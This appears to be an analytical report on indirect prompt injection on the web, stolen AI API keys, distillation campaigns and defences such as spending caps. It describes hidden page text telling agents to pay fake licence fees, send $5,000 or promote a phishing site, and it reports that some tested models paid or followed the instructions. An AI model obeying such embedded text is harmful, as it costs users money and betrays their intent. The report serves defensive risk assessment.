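The harm from hidden instructions depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes an AI that can only summarise pages as low risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a valuable target. The same hidden text might spoil a summary in one product and cost the user money in another, so limits on an agent's permissions matter even if its model usually detects the instructions.

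### Google's search of the web archive

Google published its scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. The archive adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month, mostly static pages from the English-speaking web. After filtering the matches with Gemini and then by hand, Google sorted most of what remained into six groups:

- **Pranks**, such as hidden text that makes an assistant change its tone.
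- **Guidance** from site owners who want AI summaries to include useful context.
- **Search manipulation**, in which a business tries to get assistants to recommend it over its competitors. Some of this text seemed to come from automated marketing software.
- **Deterrence**, from polite requests to stay away to a link that leads agents to a page that never finishes loading.
- **Data theft**, of which Google found only a small number of attempts. Its published example was a site owner's experiment.
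- **Destruction**, meaning commands to delete the user's files.

Google classifies only the last two as malicious. It did not find significant numbers of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

Google also repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be due to chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000.

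The number of malicious pages could rise a lot just because the snapshot grew. If the November snapshot contained 2 billion pages and the February one 2.64 billion, the number would grow by 32 percent even if malicious pages were no more common. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The number could also jump if one site added the same hidden text to all its pages. Khodayari and colleagues found one such text on 548 pages of a single site.

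Google thinks the increase shows growing interest among attackers. That may be right, but without the counts, a company cannot tell whether to expect its agents to encounter such a page every day or once in ten years.

### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and rejected more than half, leaving 12,075 confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 sites.

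- 9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion = about 8 in a million
- 285 sites ÷ 24.8 million = about 11 in a million

These are minimum figures, because the search could miss unusual wording, languages other than English and text inside images. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, but eight pages in a million is still a very small share.

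The researchers added cases from Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387 instructions on 2,042 sites. They judged each instruction's purpose from its text and sometimes assigned more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect writing or personal information from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
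| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the instructions were meant to steal data. Payments have no separate category, although a few of the 2,632 instructions with an unclear aim could have involved them.

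Disruption, which Khodayari and colleagues class as "offensive", isn't necessarily criminal. Site operators had added about 78 percent of all the instructions, and the main targets were programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models. A writer who feeds random numbers to such a program is probably protecting an article. Only 1.4 percent of the instructions were in comments and other user contributions, which would be an easy way to attack through someone else's site.

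About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction to AI agents in that copy. That fits a permanent setting by the site owner better than a scam, since scammers tend to move on when someone reports them.

#### Whether models followed the instructions

The researchers then picked 100 of the pages, each with a different instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the web server's full response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent.

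Models followed 3.9 percent of the instructions when they received the page as plain text, but only 1.1 percent when they received its code. The code shows that a passage is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Small models followed the most, at 8 percent on plain text. The code was often too long for the model, though, and about a fifth of those runs ended in an error.

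Noticing the trick was no guarantee of safety either. In six runs the model pointed out the hidden instruction and followed it anyway.

These results are weak evidence about payment fraud. The models had no tools, so they could not make payments, and most of the instructions were unlikely to fool them. A user plainly didn't ask for a summary full of nonsense, but paying a small licence fee might be part of the task.

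### A scam advert with 24 hidden messages

Unit 42 describes twelve cases, using data from Palo Alto Networks' monitoring. One of its most elaborate finds, which it had reported in December 2025, was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews adverts to approve the page. Its author disguised these attempts, for example by encoding some, writing some in several languages and making others appear only after the page had loaded.

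The scammer had a clear motive. An advert that passes review can reach many people, who then hand over their own money, so the scam works even if the AI reviewer has no access to money. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a live ad-checking system. The scammer may have used so many disguises because they were guessing what the reviewer could read.

Four of the other cases involved payments. One page had instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The others had instructions to make a donation, buy running shoes or subscribe the user to a paid plan.

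Unit 42 rates each case by the harm it would cause if it succeeded. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if whoever wrote it was joking and no agent with a database ever reads it. A high rating is a reason to check what an agent can delete, but it does not measure how likely the attack is.

Unit 42's shares also look very different from the academic counts. Data destruction made up 14.2 percent of the intents it detected. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 attempts to make a system run destructive or similar commands, about 1 percent of their total. These came from 24 of 2,042 sites, which is also about 1 percent. Unit 42 doesn't publish its total or explain how it obtained its data, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

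The two studies also differ on how often the instructions were hidden. Text in plain view was the most common method Unit 42 found, at 37.8 percent. Khodayari and colleagues found that at least 87 percent of the instructions in their sample were invisible to people. About half were in the technical headers that a server sends with a page, which Unit 42 doesn't list among its methods. A filter that removes hidden text would stop most of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' sample but miss more than a third of those in Unit 42's.

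### Shared wording and the case for organised crime

The security company Forcepoint published ten examples on 22 April 2026. Sewani found them by searching for four common phrases and presents them as evidence that attackers are using the technique. Two were meant to obtain money, including the $5,000 PayPal page from Unit 42's list.

Some of the others look less threatening than their classifications suggest. Sewani classes one as an attempt to steal API keys, but the same hidden text tells the AI not to reveal the "flag", the usual name for the solution in a hacking competition. Its author may have wanted to stop contestants from using an AI to solve the puzzle. Another page asked AI systems to credit its author and mention cows repeatedly. A third used text labeled "AI funnies" that made the AI refuse to answer.

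| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found | Attempts to get money or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | No count published | A small number aimed at data |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion archived pages, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 instructions | 13 aimed at data, payments not counted separately |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | 12 cases described, no total | 4 aimed at payments and 1 at data, among the 12 |
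| Sewani | Live sites matching four phrases | 10 cases | 2 aimed at payments, 1 labelled as key theft |

The researchers disagree most about how organised this activity is. Sewani found the same templates on several sites and suspects "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Google mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Khodayari and colleagues found even heavier reuse than Sewani, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of the instructions, but they say their data doesn't show coordination. They think the practice is becoming routine.

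Shared wording is weak evidence of a criminal group, because a search for fixed phrases will find pages that resemble each other and because people copy jokes. One template, which asks an AI to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 sites, half of all those in the academic study. Almost every site had it only once, and a particular type of server header appeared on nearly the same number of sites. A single hosting company or a default setting in some program could explain this pattern, which would then be organised in a sense but earn nobody any money.

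Common ownership of several sites that ask for money would be better evidence, and Zscaler found some.

### A $3 licence for a fake software library

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. The first used a website with documentation for a fake library, a package of ready-made code, for the programming language Python. It worked in four steps:

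1. The operator filled the site with search terms about installing the library and fixing errors, so that a coding agent with such a problem might find it.
2. The page told the agent that an error came from a missing licence, which cost $3. This was in hidden text and also in the structured data that sites provide for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text.
3. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet.
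4. After the cryptocurrency payment, the page displayed a fake API key, so the purchase appeared to have worked.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media, the other sites gave agents different reasons to make small payments, such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis. One of the ten was the running-shoe shop that Unit 42 had described in March. Its hidden text presented the purchase as part of a test. That may be another pretext, or someone may have been experimenting on agents.

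#### The test in which 4 of 26 models paid

To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four of the models paid the fee: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. That is 15 percent, far above the 1.6 percent in the summarising experiment, probably because the fee was a believable step in a programming task and the agent could pay it.

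The 15 percent is a share of the models tested, not of agents in use. Zscaler set no spending limit, because it wanted to measure the greatest possible damage, and told the agent to decide for itself which tools to use. If an agent had to ask before paying, its user could refuse. Zscaler also doesn't report how many times it ran each model, and a model might pay in one run but not in another.

The scam can make money only if agents also find the page and are able to pay. Suppose 10,000 agents read it, 1 percent of them can pay without asking for approval, and 15 percent of those do. Then 15 agents would pay, but only the 15 percent rate has any connection to Zscaler's test.

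- 10,000 × 1% = 100 agents able to pay
- 100 × 15% = 15 payments
- 15 × $3 = $45

On these assumptions, the operator would need more than 220,000 visits from agents to earn $1,000. If half the agents could pay freely, about 4,400 visits would be enough. The scam's success therefore depends much more on how people set up their agents than on how cleverly the attacker writes the hidden text.

One successful request for $5,000 would bring in as much as 1,667 licence fees. But a payment that large is more likely to exceed a limit or attract the user's attention, which may be why this operator asked for so little.

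### What would prove that the scam earned money

Zscaler found that the cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the operator may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The payments therefore don't show that any agent paid the fee.

They don't prove that the campaign earned nothing, either. Agents may have paid by card, which would leave no trace in the wallet. The operator's other sites might have used the same wallet and charged more. The running shoes, for example, cost $45. Zscaler doesn't say whether it compared the payments with prices on the other nine sites.

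Even a payment of exactly 0.0012 ether would not prove that an AI agent sent it. The operator could have sent it to test the page, or a human developer could have paid, because people who opened the site in a browser saw the same two payment options.

Convincing proof would require both an agent log showing that the agent read the page and then started the payment without the user's approval, and a record from the payment company or the blockchain showing that the money reached the operator. Stripe is well placed to help because it can see how much each payment link collected and whether customers disputed the charges. A single confirmed case would show that the attack can work outside a laboratory, but it would be profitable only if the income exceeded the costs. If ten web addresses cost $10 each a year, for instance, it would take 34 licence fees to cover them.

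OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns Zscaler described. The entry is an AI-generated summary, and Zscaler's own post reports no loss. Incident counts based on such a database could therefore include a theft that nobody has observed.

### The fake DeBank site

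In the second campaign Zscaler described, the attackers wanted AI systems to recommend their website, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. They hid text on the site instructing models to treat it as DeBank's official address and rank it first. They presumably wanted people to log in or connect their wallets there. A limit on the AI's spending would not prevent this attack, because the AI does not have to pay anyone.

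Zscaler tested which sites models trusted for DeBank. None of the models accepted a fake DeBank site when the official site was among the pages they were given. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web pages but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the fake page. An assistant that checks several sources before recommending a financial site would therefore be harder to fool, provided one of them is the real site.

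Google uses the label "search manipulation" for businesses that want assistants to recommend them, and Unit 42's examples include a spa that wanted only positive reviews. The fake DeBank used much the same method to send people to a fraudulent site, and Unit 42 rates this kind of manipulation as high severity when it promotes a phishing page. A count that treats all search manipulation as marketing could therefore hide some fraud.

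### Pranks today, or the start of a serious crime

Evidence from the public web suggests that these instructions are mostly pranks, protests and self-promotion. In the only study with full counts, attempts to steal data were a tiny minority. Even reports by security companies that sell protection contain only a handful of attempts to take money and no confirmed victims.

Scans of public web pages probably overstate the share of pranks among hidden instructions, although nobody knows by how much. Thieves, unlike jokers or protesting writers, have a reason to hide from researchers, and they can set up a site to send the instructions only to AI agents while Common Crawl receives a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss this. The scans also leave out private emails and shared documents.

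Hidden attacks should still produce victims, and someone who loses $5,000 will probably complain to the payment company and may be able to trace the payment in the agent's history. The lack of such reports is better evidence against large thefts than the mix of instructions on the web is. It is weaker evidence against $3 charges, which people may not notice or bother to dispute.

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It argues that agents are more valuable targets now that they can do more, and that attackers can use agents to cut the cost of an attack. In the past, hijacked AI systems often could not reliably carry out the attacker's commands. Progress in AI may help defenders too, since 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test did not pay. Whether the crime grows will depend partly on how quickly people let agents spend money without approval.

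The operator with ten sites is the best sign so far of someone trying to make a business of this. Unit 42 had found one of the sites by March, and Zscaler's findings were public by early July, so the operator either kept working for several months or left the pages online. If the sites made money, the operator would probably set up more with the same wallet or payment account. Researchers could watch for those. They could also publish the number of payment and data-theft attempts in each new web archive, counted by operator so that one person's many pages aren't mistaken for the work of many criminals.

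## Which attack goals the cases show to be most attractive

The operator who asked AI agents for $3 licence fees may have earned nothing, while one supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night left a company with almost $1 million in charges. The table lists victims' losses separately from attackers' income because the two amounts can differ. The skill ratings are rough judgements based on how each attack worked.

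| Case | What the attackers took or sought | How it made money | Skill needed | Largest documented loss | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laravel break-in, 2024 | Cloud credentials, use of models | Probably resale | Moderate | No actual bill, only an estimate | Good for the break-in, weak for resale |
| Storm-2139 | API keys, use of models | Paid image service | Moderate for sellers, none for users | Over $5,000, a legal threshold | Detailed allegations, no known judgment |
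| Operation Bizarre Bazaar | Use of open model servers | Discount marketplace | Low | No figure | Good for the scanning, weak for the source of what it sold |
| Jet Night | API keys, use of models | $60 subscriptions | Unclear | Almost $1 million | Google's investigation, unnamed victim |
| METR | API key, use of models | Unknown | Low | About $600,000 in free credits | Victim's own account |
| Poisoned LiteLLM packages | Secrets of every kind | Unknown | High | No figure | Strong for the attack, weak for later use |
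| Mining on AI gateways | Computing power, sometimes keys | Cryptocurrency | Low to moderate | No figure | Strong, but few cases |
| Main ARTEX campaign | API keys | Paid for further searches | Low to moderate | No figure | Agents' records, only partly verified |
| Drift | Access tokens, customer records | Extortion, perhaps by others | High | No confirmed payment, one demand for $65 million | Strong for the theft, weaker for the extortion link |
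| Fake AITOPIA extensions | Conversations, web addresses | Unknown | Moderate | No figure | Strong for the copying, none for a sale |
| Fake Python library | Payments by agents | $3 fees | Low | No confirmed payment | Strong for the attempt, none for income |

### What makes a target attractive

A thief choosing between these targets would care about what buyers will pay, how easy they are to reach, how much work the theft takes, and how soon someone is likely to stop it. A rough formula combines these:

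**expected profit = chance of success × income before someone stops the theft − cost of the attempt**

The formula doesn't include the victim's bill, so a thief who runs up $1 million in charges and earns $5,000 from them is less successful than one who sells a stolen database for $10,000.

Cloudflare, which sells protection for websites and networks, uses a similar idea in its 2026 threat report, judging risk by the ratio of an attacker's effort to the result. This ratio helps explain why attackers like simple methods, but it can make very small crimes look more attractive than they are. Spending $1 to earn $20 gives a better ratio than spending $10,000 to earn $100,000, but the profit is $19 instead of $90,000. The small crime is the better choice only for someone who can repeat it thousands of times.

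By this reasoning, credentials are the most attractive of the five goals, followed in order by model use, data, payments through agents, and disruption. The order of model use and data is the least certain.

### Credentials and the use of models

Stealing credentials is the most attractive goal because a thief doesn't have to decide in advance how to use them. A cloud credential may give access to models, customer files and rented machines, so several kinds of buyer can have a use for it. Collecting and testing credentials is also easy to automate. Owners can cancel stolen credentials, but often don't know which ones were taken. Extortionists seem to have been able to use credentials from the Drift thefts months later.

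Attackers took or looked for credentials in eight of the eleven cases. That count overstates the appeal of credentials as a separate goal, since many of the thieves wanted a key only to run models. Attackers have more than one use for such keys, though. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server where AI agents compared old and new versions of web applications, looked for the flaw that an update had fixed, and used it to attack sites. A Russian note in the settings listed model keys reserved for this work. It isn't clear whether the operator had stolen the keys.

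Stolen model access has many potential buyers, from role-players to programmers in countries where the provider offers no service. Stealing it also takes little skill if the key is already public. In another of Google's cases, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours.

But the owner then cancelled the credentials. Stolen access is worth most to someone whose customers can use it before that happens. Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that criminals pay little for a private AI account but will pay for a company's, according to Infor.pl. Company accounts probably have higher limits, and extra use is probably harder to spot on their bills.

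### Data and payments

Stolen data can be worth far more than model access, but an extortionist can usually sell it only to the victim, who may refuse to pay, as TELUS Digital reportedly did. If there had been a 1 percent chance that the company would pay the full $65 million, the demand would have been worth $650,000 on average. Nobody knows the real chance, and the thieves also had to do much more work than someone who finds a key on GitHub. However, cancelling a token doesn't recover data that thieves have already copied.

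Spies don't need to sell what they steal. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* (2026) reports Google's finding that state spies and data thieves look for companies' own models, training data, prompts and document-search systems. Data may well be more attractive to these groups than model access.

An agent that can make payments offers the most direct route to money, because the thief doesn't have to find a buyer or demand a ransom. However, the attack may well fail, and even if it succeeds, the payment company may reverse a card payment. Stealing through payments would quickly become more attractive relative to other goals if people let agents spend more freely.

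### Denial of service against AI companies

Criminals can also demand money to stop disrupting a service. They usually do this with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a server with traffic from many machines. Launching one takes little skill because "booter" services carry out attacks for a fee. Cloudflare (2026) reports that a 21-country police operation targeted more than 75,000 users of these services.

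Attackers do flood AI companies with traffic. According to Cloudflare, DDoS traffic against these companies rose by as much as 347 percent from August to September 2025, but without the August figure it is hard to tell whether there was a broad campaign or a few large attacks. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* adds that most of the very largest attacks hit telecommunications companies and internet providers, but that these attacks also hit providers of generative AI heavily.

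DDoS attackers may have shifted their attention away from AI companies in 2026. In the first half of the year, media companies received 14.2 percent of the web requests in DDoS attacks, nearly four times as many as the next industry. Cloudflare connects this with coverage of wars and the football World Cup. Cloudflare also reports that in the third quarter, short attacks typical of booter services mainly hit software, gambling and information technology companies. These figures don't show that attackers have lost interest in AI companies, since some of those may be counted in the software or technology groups.

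None of this is evidence of extortion. Cloudflare describes no ransom demands against AI companies and doesn't explain who flooded them in 2025. Activists or competitors could have done it without wanting money from the victim.

Outages aren't evidence of attacks either. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems on the same morning in 2026, but RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) points to simultaneous trouble at Microsoft's cloud service and mentions no attack.

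DDoS extortion is also a poor business by the formula above. The victim is the only buyer, and may prefer to pay a company that filters the traffic. In the third quarter of 2026, 96 percent of the network attacks that Cloudflare stopped lasted less than ten minutes. An AI company that loses sales every minute it is offline might still pay a ransom. In the known cases, however, disruption is mostly a side effect of other attacks, such as when a reseller's customers use up the victim's quota.

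### Copying a model through mass queries

Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities can send it huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation. AI companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but Google and Anthropic forbid others to use it to copy theirs.

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the senders wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it noticed the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The copying attempts it saw came from companies and researchers, not state hacking groups.

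Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of much larger campaigns. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- MiniMax: more than 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and the use of tools.
- Moonshot AI: more than 3.4 million, aimed at similar skills and at working with images.
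- DeepSeek: more than 150,000, aimed at reasoning and at grading answers, among other things.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

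In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is about nine times the total for all three companies in February. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of success, though, since many may have been useless for training.

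OpenAI found a smaller campaign in July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI hides, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, about four each, with no known success rate. Some of the early requests may have come from security researchers, who tested a related method at the beginning of July.

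#### How strong the accusations are

All these figures come from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for AI chip export restrictions, which it already supported. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence linking part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. That month, Moonshot had denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. When TechInformed reported on Anthropic's February accusations, none of the three companies had responded publicly.

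Some support comes from outside the industry. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically copied American models since 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data. Fortune (2026) also describes a dispute over what separates theft from normal industry practice.

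#### Why the suspects are competitors

A thief can sell a stolen password within minutes, but 100,000 answers from a model are valuable mainly to someone who can train another model on them. Doing so profitably takes skilled staff, expensive chips and a way to sell the result. Ordinary criminals who want a model of their own can download one for free.

They can still profit by supplying the competitors. Anthropic says the three companies got access through commercial resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Some of the demand for fraudulent accounts may therefore come from AI companies, which may also buy the customer conversations that some relays sell.

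Most companies that use a model face little risk from this. Google says the risk falls mainly on model developers and companies that provide models as a service. A competitor could target a firm that sells access to its own specialised model, such as one for financial analysis.

When a company copies another company's model, users of its own products may also be affected. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' conversations, including sensitive information, to Claude and used the answers for training.

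### Why some intruders still mined cryptocurrency

Intruders mined cryptocurrency on gateways that could reach paid models, which is odd if model access is so attractive. In the Darktrace case, the intruder may not have known what the server was. Suppose bots break into 1,000 servers by guessing passwords. A person would need 83 hours to look around each one for five minutes, but a script can install the same miner on all of them immediately. Mining might then earn more than searching for the few servers with valuable keys.

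That doesn't explain Microsoft's LiteLLM case, in which the intruders copied the keys and also prepared the server for mining. Mining could have set off an alarm that led the owner to discover the theft and cancel the keys. Thieves who expected to earn a lot from the keys had reason to avoid that risk. These intruders may have had no buyer, or they may have sold them immediately and not cared how long the keys kept working. Either way, the keys were probably worth much less to the intruders than the bill the keys could have run up for the owner.

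Skynet's operators, who also planned to mine, apparently saw model access as something to use rather than sell.

Google expects criminals to come to prefer LLMjacking, but that may therefore be true mainly of intruders who can supply a service like Jet Night. Mining will probably remain common among the rest, because miners don't need to find customers.

These explanations all came after the fact, and with enough assumptions the formula could explain almost any choice. A better test would be to watch intruders who already resell model access. If they regularly found working keys but chose mining instead, the value placed on model access here would be too high.

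### What could distort the order

The two largest losses in the table, at Jet Night's victim and METR, both come from the use of models. One reason is that every model call has a price, so investigators can add up the damage. The damage from a copied customer database is harder to measure because the theft produces no bill.

Companies are also less likely to notice when their data is copied than when access to their models is stolen. Suppose 100 companies have model access stolen and another 100 have data stolen, and 90 of the first group notice but only 10 of the second. Theft of model access would then look nine times as common in public reports, although both are equally frequent.

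Honeypots add to this bias. Pillar's sessions and the ARTEX agents' records came from honeypots, decoys that imitated AI services. These could not have recorded a theft like Drift's, in which the intruders reached the victims through a supplier.

Security companies also tend to study the attacks they can sell protection against. Cloudflare counts floods of traffic, Koi examines browser extensions and Sysdig watches cloud accounts. A catchy name such as LLMjacking also makes one type of theft easier to count and report. News outlets may report a theft of customer records through an AI product as an ordinary data breach.

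Even companies that see many kinds of misuse choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Press reports can also exaggerate the figures. CyberInsider, for example, reported Sysdig's 2024 total of requests over several months as the total for a single day.

These biases are least likely to affect credentials' first-place ranking, which is supported by evidence from victims, break-in investigations and infostealer data as well as decoys. But they could easily have put model use and data theft in the wrong order. If companies discover only a small share of data thefts, data may be the more attractive of the two, at least for groups with the skill and patience to steal it.

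Payments rank low among the attack goals in these cases. This is harder to explain by a lack of attention, because the teams that searched the web for hidden instructions had good reason to publicise any successful theft they found.

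## What the evidence changes in the order of defences

Prompt injection ranks first in a widely used list of LLM risks, although no known case includes a confirmed payment by a manipulated agent. Stolen keys led to the largest documented bills, but they don't have their own entry in the list. A company that can't put every defence in place at once has to decide whether to set its priorities by the list or by the documented losses.

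### Three rankings that measure different things

Moia and colleagues scored 52 threats with two methods that security teams commonly use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines how easy an attack is and how much technical damage it does into a score of up to 10. The Risk Rating of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, also includes the attacker's skill and motive. They averaged its eight ratings of likelihood and its four of damage, each from 0 to 9, and multiplied the two averages, for a maximum score of 81.

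The two methods rate API key theft differently. Its CVSS score was 5.8 ("medium"), and 25 threats scored higher. Its Risk Rating was 44.5 ("critical"), the fifth highest. Running up charges on someone else's paid access was also medium under CVSS (6.9) and critical under Risk Rating (40.5).

The CVSS score is low because Moia and colleagues assumed the theft would require a complex attack and some action by a user. A thief who finds a working key in public code needs neither. With those two assumptions changed and the rest kept the same, the score is 8.3, and only one of the 52 threats scored higher.

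Moia and colleagues call the scores their own interpretations. They left out business impact, such as the size of a bill, because it varies between companies. They also assumed that each target had the relevant weakness. Their ranking therefore helps a designer judge how much damage an attack could do to a vulnerable system, but it doesn't measure how many companies leave their keys exposed.

OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. According to ReversingLabs, the project this time also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter.

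Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the same explanation would fit any well-known risk with few incidents. If it is right, companies with weak defences should be losing money to injection, and there is little sign of that so far.

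It is also unclear how OWASP combined the two sources. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list, as the only risk on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. If it ranked second in both, the weighted average of its ranks would be 2. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its average would be at least 3.5, and it would not be first on the list, as it is now. OWASP must have used something other than a weighted average of ranks, perhaps the number of votes and incidents behind each entry.

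The incident data has a more serious gap for key theft. A vulnerability database lists flaws in software, so it would include the flaw in LiteLLM's guardrail tester but not a theft with a valid key, where the software worked as designed. Such a count therefore tends to miss cases like the loss of almost $1 million by Jet Night's victim. OWASP does cover stolen credentials under "unbounded consumption" (uncontrolled use of a model), which rose from tenth place to sixth.

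| Threat | CVSS score | Risk Rating | Place in the 2026 Top 10 | Largest documented loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of an API key | 5.8 (medium) | 44.5 (critical) | No entry of its own | Almost $1 million |
| Use of someone else's paid access | 6.9 (medium) | 40.5 (critical) | Part of sixth place | The same loss |
| Tampering with software the product depends on | 7.5 (high) | 48.9 (critical) | Fourth | No figure |
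| Prompts that override a model's instructions | 7.6 (high) | 20.7 (high) | First | No confirmed payment |

A team designing a new product will get the most from Moia and colleagues, who connect each threat to design choices, such as whether the model runs on a user's device or on a server. OWASP's list is a good guide to what developers should test in an application, including problems that can occur without an attacker, such as a model's wrong answer triggering a wrong action. The order based on documented losses is most useful to a company that already has cloud and model accounts and wants to avoid a large bill this year. It is a poor guide to products that hardly existed when the losses occurred, such as agents that can spend money freely, and it gives more weight to thefts that show up on a bill.

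### Short-lived keys with few permissions

Protecting keys comes first when defences are ranked by documented losses. A short-lived key limits how long a thief can use it. To get one, a program proves its identity to another service, which issues a temporary key and regularly replaces it.

If each key lasted an hour, a thief spending at Jet Night's rate could still run up $125,000 in charges. At METR's average rate, the loss would be about $1,200 instead of $600,000. Expiry therefore protects much better against slow theft than fast theft. It fails if the thief controls the machine that receives the new keys. The thief in the METR case had added a login key to the researcher's machine and might have been able to collect each replacement.

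The owner can also limit what a key may do. A key for a customer-service assistant needs access to one or two models, but not the right to create more keys, switch on services or raise quotas. Kirk recommends restricting each key to the company's own internet addresses. A thief could not then use a copied key from home, but an intruder who had rented machines inside the company's cloud still could.

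Permission to switch on AI services deserves particular attention because intruders used it to start running up charges in several of Mandiant's cases. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant advises defenders to start by watching for changes to AI accounts and services. A company that doesn't use models can block the services altogether, but this only works if an intruder with administrator rights can't undo the block.

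Besides stolen keys, thieves use stolen session tokens to get in. Kirk recommends continuously checking sessions for signs of a different user and ending any that show them. Okta sells a product that does this, but the advice is sound because a stronger login can't protect a session that has already started.

### Secret scanning

Secret scanning, which searches code and documents for strings that look like keys, works best on a developer's machine, before the code goes online. In Entro's experiment, thieves took 17 minutes on average to try a key after it was published, so a nightly scan would usually find it too late.

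When a scanner finds a key, someone also has to cancel it. Deleting the key from the code isn't enough, because someone may have copied it and older versions of the code may still contain it. If cancelling a key would stop a product, staff may hesitate until they have a replacement, so it helps to practise replacing keys in advance.

A code scanner would not have found the keys that infostealers took from laptops, or the passwords in the support cases that the Drift thieves copied. Companies can also scan their support systems, but not their customers' laptops.

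### What a spending cap can and can't stop

A hard cap makes the provider or gateway refuse further requests once spending reaches a set amount. An alert only sends a message, and the spending continues until someone acts.

Suppose a company sets a cap of $5,000 a day. At Jet Night's rate of $125,000 an hour, the thief reaches it in 2.4 minutes:

- $5,000 ÷ $125,000 an hour = 0.04 hours
- 0.04 hours × 60 = 2.4 minutes

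A daily alert might arrive after the thief has finished, since Jet Night's supplier ran up the whole bill in less than eight hours. The $5,000 daily cap is much less effective against a patient thief than against a fast one. A thief who uses the full $5,000 every day for 21 days costs the owner $105,000, and one who takes $1,000 a day may never reach the cap.

| Theft | Cost without a cap | Cost with a $5,000 daily cap |
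|---|---|---|
| $125,000 an hour for 8 hours | $1 million | $5,000 |
| $28,600 a day for 21 days | About $600,000 | $105,000 |
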